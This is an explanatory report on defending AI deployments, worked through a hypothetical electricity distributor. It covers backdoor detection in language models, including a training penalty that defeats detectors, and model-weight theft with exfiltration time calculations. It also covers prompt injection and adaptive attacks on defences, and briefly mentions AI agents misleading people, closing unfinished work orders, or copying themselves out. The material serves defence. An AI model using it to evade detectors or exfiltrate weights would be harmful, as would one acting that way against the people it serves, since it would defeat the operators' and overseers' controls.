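Independent evidence is better on how an attacker might get in. One of the two devices is the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control a server remotely even when it is switched off. In 2026 the researcher HD Moore, whose company sells security products, disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in such controllers and related systems. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that his findings raised the share of controllers on internal networks that an attacker could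 enter without cracking a password from about 12 per cent to a third. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's own researchers found in controller firmware, with nine working exploits. It remains unclear how many operators leave the memory protections off.

Cruder interference with memory is easier to notice. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit in a chip's memory. The distributor's staff would notice such a drop within the hour. A targeted change like Eclypsium's could go unnoticed, so the distributor should check that its provider has turned on the memory protections and keeps management controllers on a separate network.

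### Searching the finished model

Valid records can accompany a bad model, so the distributor would also like to test the model itself. However, ordinary tests seldom include the input that triggers a backdoor. Suppose the distributor has 400 substations and a backdoor makes the model close any work order that mentions one particular substation. A test on 500 random work orders would include that substation about once, and the wrong answer would look like a normal mistake. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as a type of document and a particular company's name. Testers would be even less likely to find these by chance.

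The largest research programme on the problem was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast but performs much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests. The programme didn't cover models above 7 billion parameters, and the distributor's model is ten times that size.

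Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner prompts a model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring phrases in the output, and ranks them by how much they affect the model's answers and its attention (how it weighs the words in its input). Microsoft tested the scanner on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed phrase, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

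The scanner depends on the model reproducing its poisoned training data when sampled. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, and found that only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to the trigger. The scanner may therefore work better for fixed phrases than for triggers that depend on tone or meaning.

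*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger from the weights alone. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word fragment in the vocabulary. It then compares each score with the scores from a few clean fine-tunes of the same model, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same fragments every time. In one test, the trigger phrase was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 fragments. This method would suit the distributor, which has the original download and could produce clean fine-tunes from reports it trusts. But the experiments used small models, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

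The table gives the rates for whole models. The second row is the result Khilar cites as the best for methods that run the model.

| Method | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar, weights only | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | Flagged 0 of 6, after a correction for differences in training |
| Best method that runs the model, cited by Khilar | Detected 36 of 41 | No false alarms |
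| Tanveer, several tests combined | Labelled 4 of 5 "backdoored" and 1 "suspicious" | Labelled all 17 "suspicious" |

The samples of models are small. A detector that wrongly flags 39 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of six. Khilar also cites a study of a weights-only detector whose performance fell sharply with model size. It ranked backdoored models above clean ones every time at 1.5 billion parameters but only 65 per cent of the time at 7 billion, compared with 50 per cent for random ranking.

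None of these rates allows for an attacker who knows the detector, and the detectors are weakest against attackers with the most control over the training pipeline. Khilar trained models with an added penalty that suppressed the signal the method looks for. Detection fell to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy was unchanged. An intruder in the training pipeline can add such a penalty, unlike a contractor who can only submit false reports. Khilar also reviews cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find, though these proofs cover other kinds of network, not today's large language models.

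Other detectors examine each input as the model runs. *LoRAScan* (2026), which covers models fine-tuned with small add-on sets of weights, scored above 96 per cent on both of its accuracy measures across 24,950 test inputs, half of them backdoored. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on models that generate text differently from the distributor's. The detector flagged 5.2 to 7.6 per cent of clean prompts. If the distributor receives 600 emails a day, those rates would mean 31 to 46 false alarms daily.

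### 59 alarms and 9 backdoors

The chance that a flagged model is actually backdoored depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. It would flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being backdoored.

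A clean result is more informative in this example. About 941 models pass, and one of them is backdoored, so passing lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This assumes the attacker hasn't prepared for the detector. If the attacker has, passing may not lower the probability at all.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the true share of models that are backdoored. If only one model in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real when 1 per cent of models are backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's rate is that low, researchers would have to test it on about 330 clean models with no false alarms. Khilar had only 6 clean models, and Tanveer had 17.

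Running a second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same rates, both would flag about 8 backdoored models and 2 or 3 clean ones, so about 77 per cent of double alarms would be real. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team. But some clean models will probably trigger both detectors. TrojAI found many "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that a model learns from untampered data and that behave much like backdoors. If most past reports from one substation were duplicates, the distributor's model might learn, without any attack, to close every work order that mentions that substation.

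Detectors that name a suspected trigger make alarms easier to resolve, because the distributor can put the phrase into test work orders and see what the agent does. If the agent closes them all, the model is dangerous, whether an attacker or an accident made it so. The distributor should then replace the model instead of trying to repair it, since Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone.

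## How are model weights kept from an intruder who is already inside?

A developer can't revoke a stolen copy of a model as it could a stolen credential. The thief can run the copy on other machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief would avoid nearly all the expense.

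A model uses its weights to produce every token, so the machines that serve it keep them in memory all day, usually unencrypted, while answering requests from the internet. Encrypting the stored file prevents someone who steals a disk from reading the weights, but it does little against an intruder who controls a machine that has already decrypted them.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each named for the attacker it should withstand. They excluded tampering with weights from the scheme.

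| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Only relevant staff have access, and the system logs it |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers, encrypted in storage, and staff track the copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
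| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not in production use |

The assume-compromise principle first appears at SL3, where RAND tells defenders to expect attackers with access or abilities nobody predicted. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed.

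The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has shown that a system built to either would keep such an attacker out. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

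### Work towards SL5

In an August 2025 essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, called for a national effort to reach the top level, SL5. Nevo argued that AI models would increasingly strengthen even attackers with few resources. By then an industry group, the SL5 Task Force, was already working toward SL5. One of its leaders, Thiergart (2025), described it in a talk, *Security*, as a group of about 40 people who wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years.

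Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could activate it within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

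In the draft, models train and run on a network with no outside connections. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas within that network that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single site and has a limit on outgoing data. Staff must carry any transfer above that limit on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

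This design is mainly meant for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and whose models are worth more for internal work than for sale to customers. It therefore largely avoids the problem of serving the public. A company that sells access to its best model would still have to connect something to the internet, and RAND had already said that serving customers at SL5 would need further research.

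Laboratories' public claims are more modest. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also lists Anthropic among the companies that limit outgoing data. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which notes that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. Banerjee and Aarne say RAND's recommendations have not been fully implemented. Companies can't responsibly publish every detail of their defences, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

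### Copies, interfaces and insiders

An intruder can bypass a well-guarded server if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on an ordinary one. At SL3, RAND allows only a few centrally managed copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new one. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. These limits complicate recovery, because each backup is another copy that could be stolen and needs the same protection as the original.

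Most staff who work with a model don't need to read its weights. A narrow interface lets them use the model through a few functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers, for example, can send and receive text. The review has to consider repeated use, because a function that returns one weight per call can expose all of them if someone calls it enough times. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models fail this review because they give users all the weights.

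Under SL3, researchers who need more freedom can also work in a sealed room on an isolated network, or run any code they like on a server that returns very little data. RAND suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Another suggestion is a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take about 83 years with one account but only 20 months with all 50, so the number of accounts matters as much as the quota.

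Even customers can learn something about the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which attackers used ordinary queries to recover approximate weights or details of a model's architecture. Attackers may also train an imitation on a model's answers (distillation), although the original's refusals might keep the imitation from learning the most dangerous abilities. The paper recommends detecting such attacks at the interface and, if they prove practical, limiting each user's queries.

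SL3 also requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no emergency command that skips the step. An intruder with two employees' laptops could still propose a change on one and approve it on the other. SL4 therefore adds a delay between proposal and approval, for example 24 hours, so that other staff have time to notice and object.

Insiders are harder to deal with because they already have legitimate access. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. It also recommends that staff know how to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases in which employees were convicted of stealing data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Another measure is a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers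 an alarm when anyone opens it, but many experts consider decoys ineffective.

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers, with interviews of employees and their references for the top two. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough and suggest that governments may have to help. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but defer measures specific to that threat to later versions of the draft.

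### Encryption while the model runs

Confidential computing protects data from the machine that processes it. The weights reach the AI chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The chip returns only encrypted data or permitted output to the host computer, so an intruder with full administrator rights on the host would find the weights only in encrypted form.

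RAND adds three conditions: the key must never leave the protected area, the area may run only audited and signed code, and that code may output only the model's answer. Without the last condition, an intruder could use the approved program to output the weights. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, although in 2024 they considered it unready for production on AI chips.

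Hardware protection for model weights still had gaps as of March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so that processor must also be trusted. They want the AI chip to handle both functions itself. Chip makers' security claims also generally exclude physical attacks, so they don't cover an intruder who can open the server.

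A subtler threat is what the draft calls a composition attack, in which an intruder requests operations that are individually permitted but together extract the weights. The chip could be designed to accept operations only in an approved order, or the operations could be merged into larger blocks that engineers have checked as a whole. Chip features take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them by 2028 has to persuade its supplier well before then. It also has to trust the factory, since a chip altered during manufacture could bypass every other protection.

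### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are unusual secrets because they are so large. A password fits in one message, but a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A limit on outgoing data can therefore slow a theft that nobody has noticed. The time needed is

theft time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × total outgoing rate).

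Transferring the terabyte out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

The theft could take less than nine days, because the thief doesn't need every bit. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which halves the file in this example. A model may also be divided into specialised parts, and stealing a quarter of them might be dangerous enough. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

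| What the thief takes | Outgoing limit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, the full weights | 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 500 gigabytes, at 4 bits per weight | 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days |
| 100 gigabytes, RAND's tenfold allowance | 10 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 100 gigabytes | Four links at 10 megabits per second each | 5.6 hours |
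| 100 gigabytes | 5 per cent of the full weights per year | 2 years |

The fifth row shows why a limit has to cover all channels together. The last row uses RAND's example for SL4, in which hardware such as a cable that can't carry more data enforces the limit.

The margin also depends on how quickly someone notices the intruder. The Hugging Face intruder spent about two and a half days inside. At 10 megabits per second, that is enough to send 270 gigabytes, about a quarter of the full weights but nearly three times the size of the compressed version. In the Drift theft, about five months passed between the first entry and the revocation of the tokens. Keeping 100 gigabytes from leaving in that time would require a total limit of about 62 kilobits per second.

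Limits this low interfere with legitimate use. For a terabyte of weights, RAND's limit of 5 per cent a year is about 12.7 kilobits per second. If a token takes about four bytes, that is enough for about 400 tokens a second, or ten users receiving 40 tokens a second each. A company could serve 10,000 users by running 1,000 servers, each with its own limit. But an intruder who controlled all 1,000 could copy the full terabyte in about a week by taking a different piece of the weights from each.

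RAND's experts debated limits on outgoing data heatedly. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes them as among the most straightforward and effective defences. Both sides have a point, because the usefulness of a limit depends on how much ordinary output the system must send. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. This condition is easier to meet for an internal research model than for a popular chatbot.

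Developers can reduce the ordinary traffic by compressing answers, processing bulky results before they leave the enclave, and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, which lets a message leave only in reply to a request from outside. The intruder then needs an accomplice who poses as a customer, and identity checks on customers make that riskier. The intruder could still hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers, so the paper also proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers.

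Watermarks hidden in the weights might help prove where a stolen copy came from, but they don't prevent the theft. Limits on outgoing data also don't protect the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away some techniques.

### What the distributor still has to protect

The example distributor started from a model that anyone can download, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. The distributor would waste money by keeping the original in an isolated enclave, limiting outgoing data to protect it, or vetting staff because they can read it. The distributor still has to make sure that nobody alters its copy.

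The fine-tuned version is different because a thief could question it without logs or limits and might extract passages from the maintenance reports about faulty equipment or unrepaired lines. The thief could also test malicious emails on the exact model that reads the company's mail instead of on the public version.

A limit on outgoing bandwidth offers the distributor little protection. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder could copy out the whole fine-tuned model in about 31 hours. An intruder who already has the public version needs only the differences. If the distributor fine-tunes with a small set of add-on weights, those might total 400 megabytes and take about five minutes to copy. All 40,000 reports, at 2,000 bytes each, would take about a minute.

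The distributor should therefore protect the fine-tuned weights as it protects the reports, by encrypting them, keeping few copies and limiting access to the accounts that train and serve the model. It should also remove passwords, customers' names and gate codes from the reports before each week's training, since a model can't reveal details it wasn't trained on.

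## How is damage contained when an agent, connector or document turns hostile?

The example distributor's agent reads incoming mail and 1.2 million files, and it can open and close work orders. Before the company installed it, separate programs held these permissions, so the mail server couldn't close a work order and the work-order system couldn't read mail. The integration layer removes that separation, because the agent is useful only if it can carry information from one system to another. Anyone who controls the agent can use all its permissions together.

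*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that an attacker has redirected while its login stays valid. The paper studies agents on shared supercomputers, where an agent inherits the files, tools and network access of the person who starts it. Stolen data can leave through the agent's encrypted connection to its model, which the site has approved and can't inspect. If the distributor lets its agent answer mail, stolen data can leave more simply in the replies.

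### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) published joint advice on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories.

| Category | What the agencies warn about | An example at the distributor |
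|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity | The agent handles faults but can also open personnel files |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, weak separation, or permissions that the system checks only at start-up | A permission withdrawn at noon works until the agent restarts |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misleads people or follows an attacker | An agent told to reduce the backlog closes unfinished orders |
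| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A false repair notice passes from the mail agent to the agent that schedules crews |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions and scattered logs hide the cause of an action | Nobody can tell which email led to a closure |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" when deploying them. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said that no agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

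By this standard the distributor's agent is doubtful because, although sorting mail is low-risk, closing work orders isn't. The agencies also suggest looking for safer alternatives. A form for crews to report finished repairs would do part of the agent's job without a language model.

The guidance lists dozens of measures without ranking them or giving evidence of how well each works, so a company with a small security team has to look elsewhere for both.

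### Retrieval, connectors, memory and delegated access

Hostile text can reach an agent by several routes besides email, including document retrieval. A search program finds files related to a request and puts passages from them into the model's input, and any of those passages may contain an attacker's instructions. Retrieval can also reveal information the requester isn't allowed to see, because the search usually runs with the agent's access instead of the requester's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

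If the distributor's agent searches the whole store for every request, a contractor who asks about a transformer might receive a passage from a personnel file. The search program should filter out files the requester isn't allowed to open before the model sees them. Telling the model to keep a passage secret is much weaker protection, since a later message may get it to reveal the passage. A stranger who emails the company has no right to any internal file, so when the agent handles incoming mail, it should search only the files needed for the task.

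Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. A tool's answer can carry instructions back to the model. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions. Attackers can publish a connector under a name that resembles a real one. The distributor can reduce these risks by keeping a list of approved connectors, fixing their versions, and using plain descriptions in a standard format.

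An agent's memory is the notes it keeps from one session to the next. An instruction in a March email could end up in those notes as a supposed customer preference and influence a work order in June, long after anyone would connect it with the email. The distributor should record where every note came from and keep notes from outsiders out of decisions about work orders.

Delegated credentials let an agent act on behalf of a person or a service account. Companies often grant too much access through them. Errico mentions a calendar integration with administrator rights over an entire workspace and a database reader that could also write. The stolen Drift tokens were delegated credentials too. The Five Eyes agencies describe an attacker who compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's access to finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker then alters contracts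 and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the agent's own account made every change.

### Why filters are not enough

Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to disregard instructions in documents, marking outsiders' text with special characters, or having a second model screen the text first. In one study cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

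Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly. Anthropic reported that attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent (1 − 0.953^10) for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. The lower measured rates suggest that some tasks resist attack better than others. Newer models may resist attack better on all tasks, but an attacker can send the distributor a hundred emails at almost no cost.

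*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not eliminate it. It adds that the studies it covers use different agents, attacks and measures of success, so their figures are hard to compare. Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks with little effort, but some hostile emails will get past them.

### A separate identity for each agent

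Containment starts with giving every agent its own account and secret key. The company keeps a register of agents and their keys, and refuses any that aren't on it. When agents share a key, nobody can tell from the logs which one acted, and revoking the key stops them all.

Separate identities also let the distributor divide the work among agents. One could read mail, another could search files and a third could change work orders. Someone who stole the mail agent's key would get only the mail. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend this kind of division. They would also bar agents from changing their own permissions, or from passing permissions on without a recorded grant and an expiry time.

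*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper on Google's plans for access control, calls for an industry standard under which every request identifies the agent, the person who controls it and the task. This would help the distributor trace a wrongly closed order to the email behind it. But dividing the work between agents doesn't help if the mail agent copies a hostile sentence into its summary and the work-order agent follows it.

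### How many files a stolen credential exposes

The same agencies recommend replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when a job ends. Each should cover only the resources, operations and time the job needs. The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a thief copies the file-search credential and reads 100 files a minute. Then

files exposed = the smaller of (files the credential can open) and (files read per minute × minutes of access).

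A thief who reads 100 files a minute with a stolen credential can read a store of 1.2 million files in about 8.3 days, so a credential valid for 90 days exposes the whole store. A credential valid for 15 minutes exposes at most 1,500 files, or 0.125 per cent of the store.

The figure of 1,500 holds only if the thief can't get another credential. Programs often renew short-lived credentials automatically, by presenting a longer-lived one or by proving that they run on an approved machine. A thief who has the longer-lived credential, or who controls the machine, can renew every 15 minutes and have the whole store after 800 renewals, in the same 8.3 days. In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because the agent fetches a new one and reads the files itself. Short validity works well against a credential that leaks through a log or a misdirected email, but does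 little against someone who controls the agent.

In that case, the exposure depends on how soon someone stops the renewals. An intruder who stayed for two and a half days, as the one at Hugging Face did, could read 360,000 files. Limits on scope and rate reduce this number even before anyone notices the intrusion.

Suppose the files are divided evenly among 400 substations, with 3,000 files for each. A credential scoped to one substation exposes only those 3,000 files, however often the attacker renews it. The service that issues credentials has to set the scope from an existing work order, because an attacker who could name any substation would request all 400 in turn. This agent can open work orders itself, so the service should accept only orders opened by someone else.

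To set the rate limit, suppose the agent handles 600 emails a day and needs five files for each, which is 3,000 files a day, or about two a minute. A limit of 10 a minute leaves room for busy periods and reduces the 360,000 files to 36,000.

| Credential for the file store | Files exposed |
|---|---|
| Valid for 90 days, 100 files a minute | 1.2 million, after 8.3 days |
| Valid for 15 minutes, no renewal, 100 files a minute | 1,500 |
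| Valid for 15 minutes, renewed for 2.5 days, 100 files a minute | 360,000 |
| Valid for 15 minutes, renewed for 2.5 days, 10 files a minute | 36,000 |
| Valid for 15 minutes, renewed for 2.5 days, one substation only | 3,000 |
| Valid for 15 minutes, no renewal, 10 files a minute | 150 |

The table treats all files as equally valuable, but a thief who can search the store will open the most useful files first, and 150 may be enough. Actions need much stricter limits than reading, because at 100 actions a minute an attacker could close 1,500 work orders before a 15-minute credential expires.

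### Checking each action on each resource

Even a narrow credential permits every action within its scope, whether or not the action makes sense. Google's earlier zero-trust system, BeyondCorp, decided which applications a person could open. Valente and Zalewski want to move the decision to the individual document and operation. Their design works in four steps:

1. AI software prepares facts in advance about each person and agent, their current assignments and the sensitivity of each document. This keeps the delay short when a request arrives.
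2. The system collects records of recent activity, including agents' inputs, plans and tool calls.
3. For each request, fixed rules set a minimum standard. A reasoning engine, which is also an AI system, then considers the context and allows the request, denies it or issues a challenge.
4. A challenge demands more evidence, such as a touch on a security key or approval from the document's owner. If the risk looks serious, the system withdraws some or all of the user's access, in some cases until the security team has spoken to the user.

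One example is SalesGenie, an invented agent that is allowed to read sales reports and tries to open a secret strategy document. BeyondCorp allows this because the agent, its user and the machine are all valid. The new design requires the user's work assignment to match a secret document, and this user works only on financial-services accounts in the American Northeast. Because the assignment doesn't match, the user must confirm the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document.

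The distributor could use a simpler rule that lets the agent close a work order only if a crew has recorded the repair from its own device.

Some actions are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. Errico notes that an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but sending an email right after reading the records may be a leak. AARM therefore tracks the whole session.

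Valente and Zalewski describe a vision and report no measurements, but Li and colleagues tested AEGIS, the supercomputer system they built. AEGIS gives each agent a list of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes its task requires, and monitors what the agent does. Depending on the severity of a violation, it slows the agent down, withdraws access to files, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes the credentials. In their tests, checking agents against these limits alone detected 75 per cent of attacks. Adding known attack patterns raised detection to 100 per cent, with no false alarms on the normal work they tested. The researchers chose the attacks, so 75 per cent is probably a better guide to how well AEGIS would detect new ones. An attack that stays within the limits would get through.

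### Keeping outsiders' text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach changes how the agent makes decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes reliable guarantees as unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current language models, and recommends building agents for limited tasks instead.

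One way to apply the principle is the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, it uses two models. The privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. The quarantined model reads that text and returns values but can't call tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds checks on where each value came from. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes how it turns a task into a short program and lets ordinary software enforce the rules. At the distributor, it could work like this:

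1. A dispatcher writes the task: when an email reports a finished repair, find the order, check the crew's record and close the order if the record confirms the repair. The privileged model writes a program for this without seeing any email.
2. The quarantined model reads an email and returns an order number. An email that demands copies of every file achieves nothing, because this model has no tools and the program contains no step for sending files.
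3. The software that runs the program labels the order number as coming from an outside email.
4. Before the program closes the order, a security policy checks the labels. It permits the closure only if the evidence of repair comes from the crew's record.

The labels matter because an attacker who can't add a step to the program may still be able to change the values that an existing step uses. Without the policy, a false order number in an email could make the program close the wrong order.

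Labels can miss indirect influence. Suppose a carelessly written program closes order 4417 whenever the quarantined model answers "yes, repaired". The number 4417 has a trusted label because it comes from the company's own records, but the email determines whether the order is closed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that labels which follow only the data are not enough for programs that branch this way. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also labeling whatever depends on an untrusted answer.

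A similar system, FIDES, has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they limit what an attacker can do. The distributor should leave this exception off, as it was in the system's own tests, because a single false "yes" can leave a damaged line unrepaired.

Some useful tasks don't fit the pattern because the untrusted text has to determine the actions, as when a manufacturer emails a ten-step inspection procedure for the agent to carry out. CaMeL also doesn't protect people from misleading text, so a dispatcher could still read a summary that wrongly lists a line as safe. Information can still leak out indirectly, in two ways demonstrated in the CaMeL paper.

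The distributor has another gap because, as Narisetty and colleagues note, work on these defences normally assumes the attacker doesn't control the weights. If both models use the distributor's fine-tuned weights, a backdoor in them triggered by a substation's name could make the privileged model write a harmful program as soon as a dispatcher mentions that substation. Separating the two models wouldn't prevent this, though the policy on closing orders would still apply.

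### Security and lost usefulness

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. The CaMeL paper reports that no attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and inputs. A company can add Progent to an existing agent without rewriting the agent, as CaMeL requires. The researchers also wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, a language model that writes and updates the rules.

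| Design and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' test | None of the kind it covers | 77%, against 84% undefended | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| Progent, developers' test | 1.0%, against 39.9% undefended | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Progent, repeat test, standard attack | 4.2%, against 25.8% undefended | 27.1%, against 45.2% undefended | About 15 times the model calls |
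| Progent, repeat test, attack aimed at Progent | 2.6% | 25.8% | About 15 times the model calls |

In the repeat test, the agent failed about 40 per cent of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with about 8 per cent for CaMeL. The loss varied widely between applications. In banking, Progent cut the attack success rate from 19.0 to 1.9 per cent, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On a set of email and calendar tasks, no attack had succeeded even without Progent, but adding it cut the share of tasks completed from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent. The distributor would therefore learn more from a trial on its own work orders than from either average.

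The repeat test was small, with a weak 7-billion-parameter model and eight tasks per application, and the results have not been peer reviewed. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle. They concede that their special attack may have failed because its polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey it. Nobody has yet tested designs like Progent and CaMeL against determined attackers as thoroughly as the 12 failed filters were tested.

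### Human approval

If no rule can settle whether an action is safe, a person can decide. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The gate blocks dangerous actions, permits low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. At the distributor, the agent could freely search files for the current order, could never delete logs, and would need a supervisor's approval to close an order. Under the Five Eyes guidance, designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

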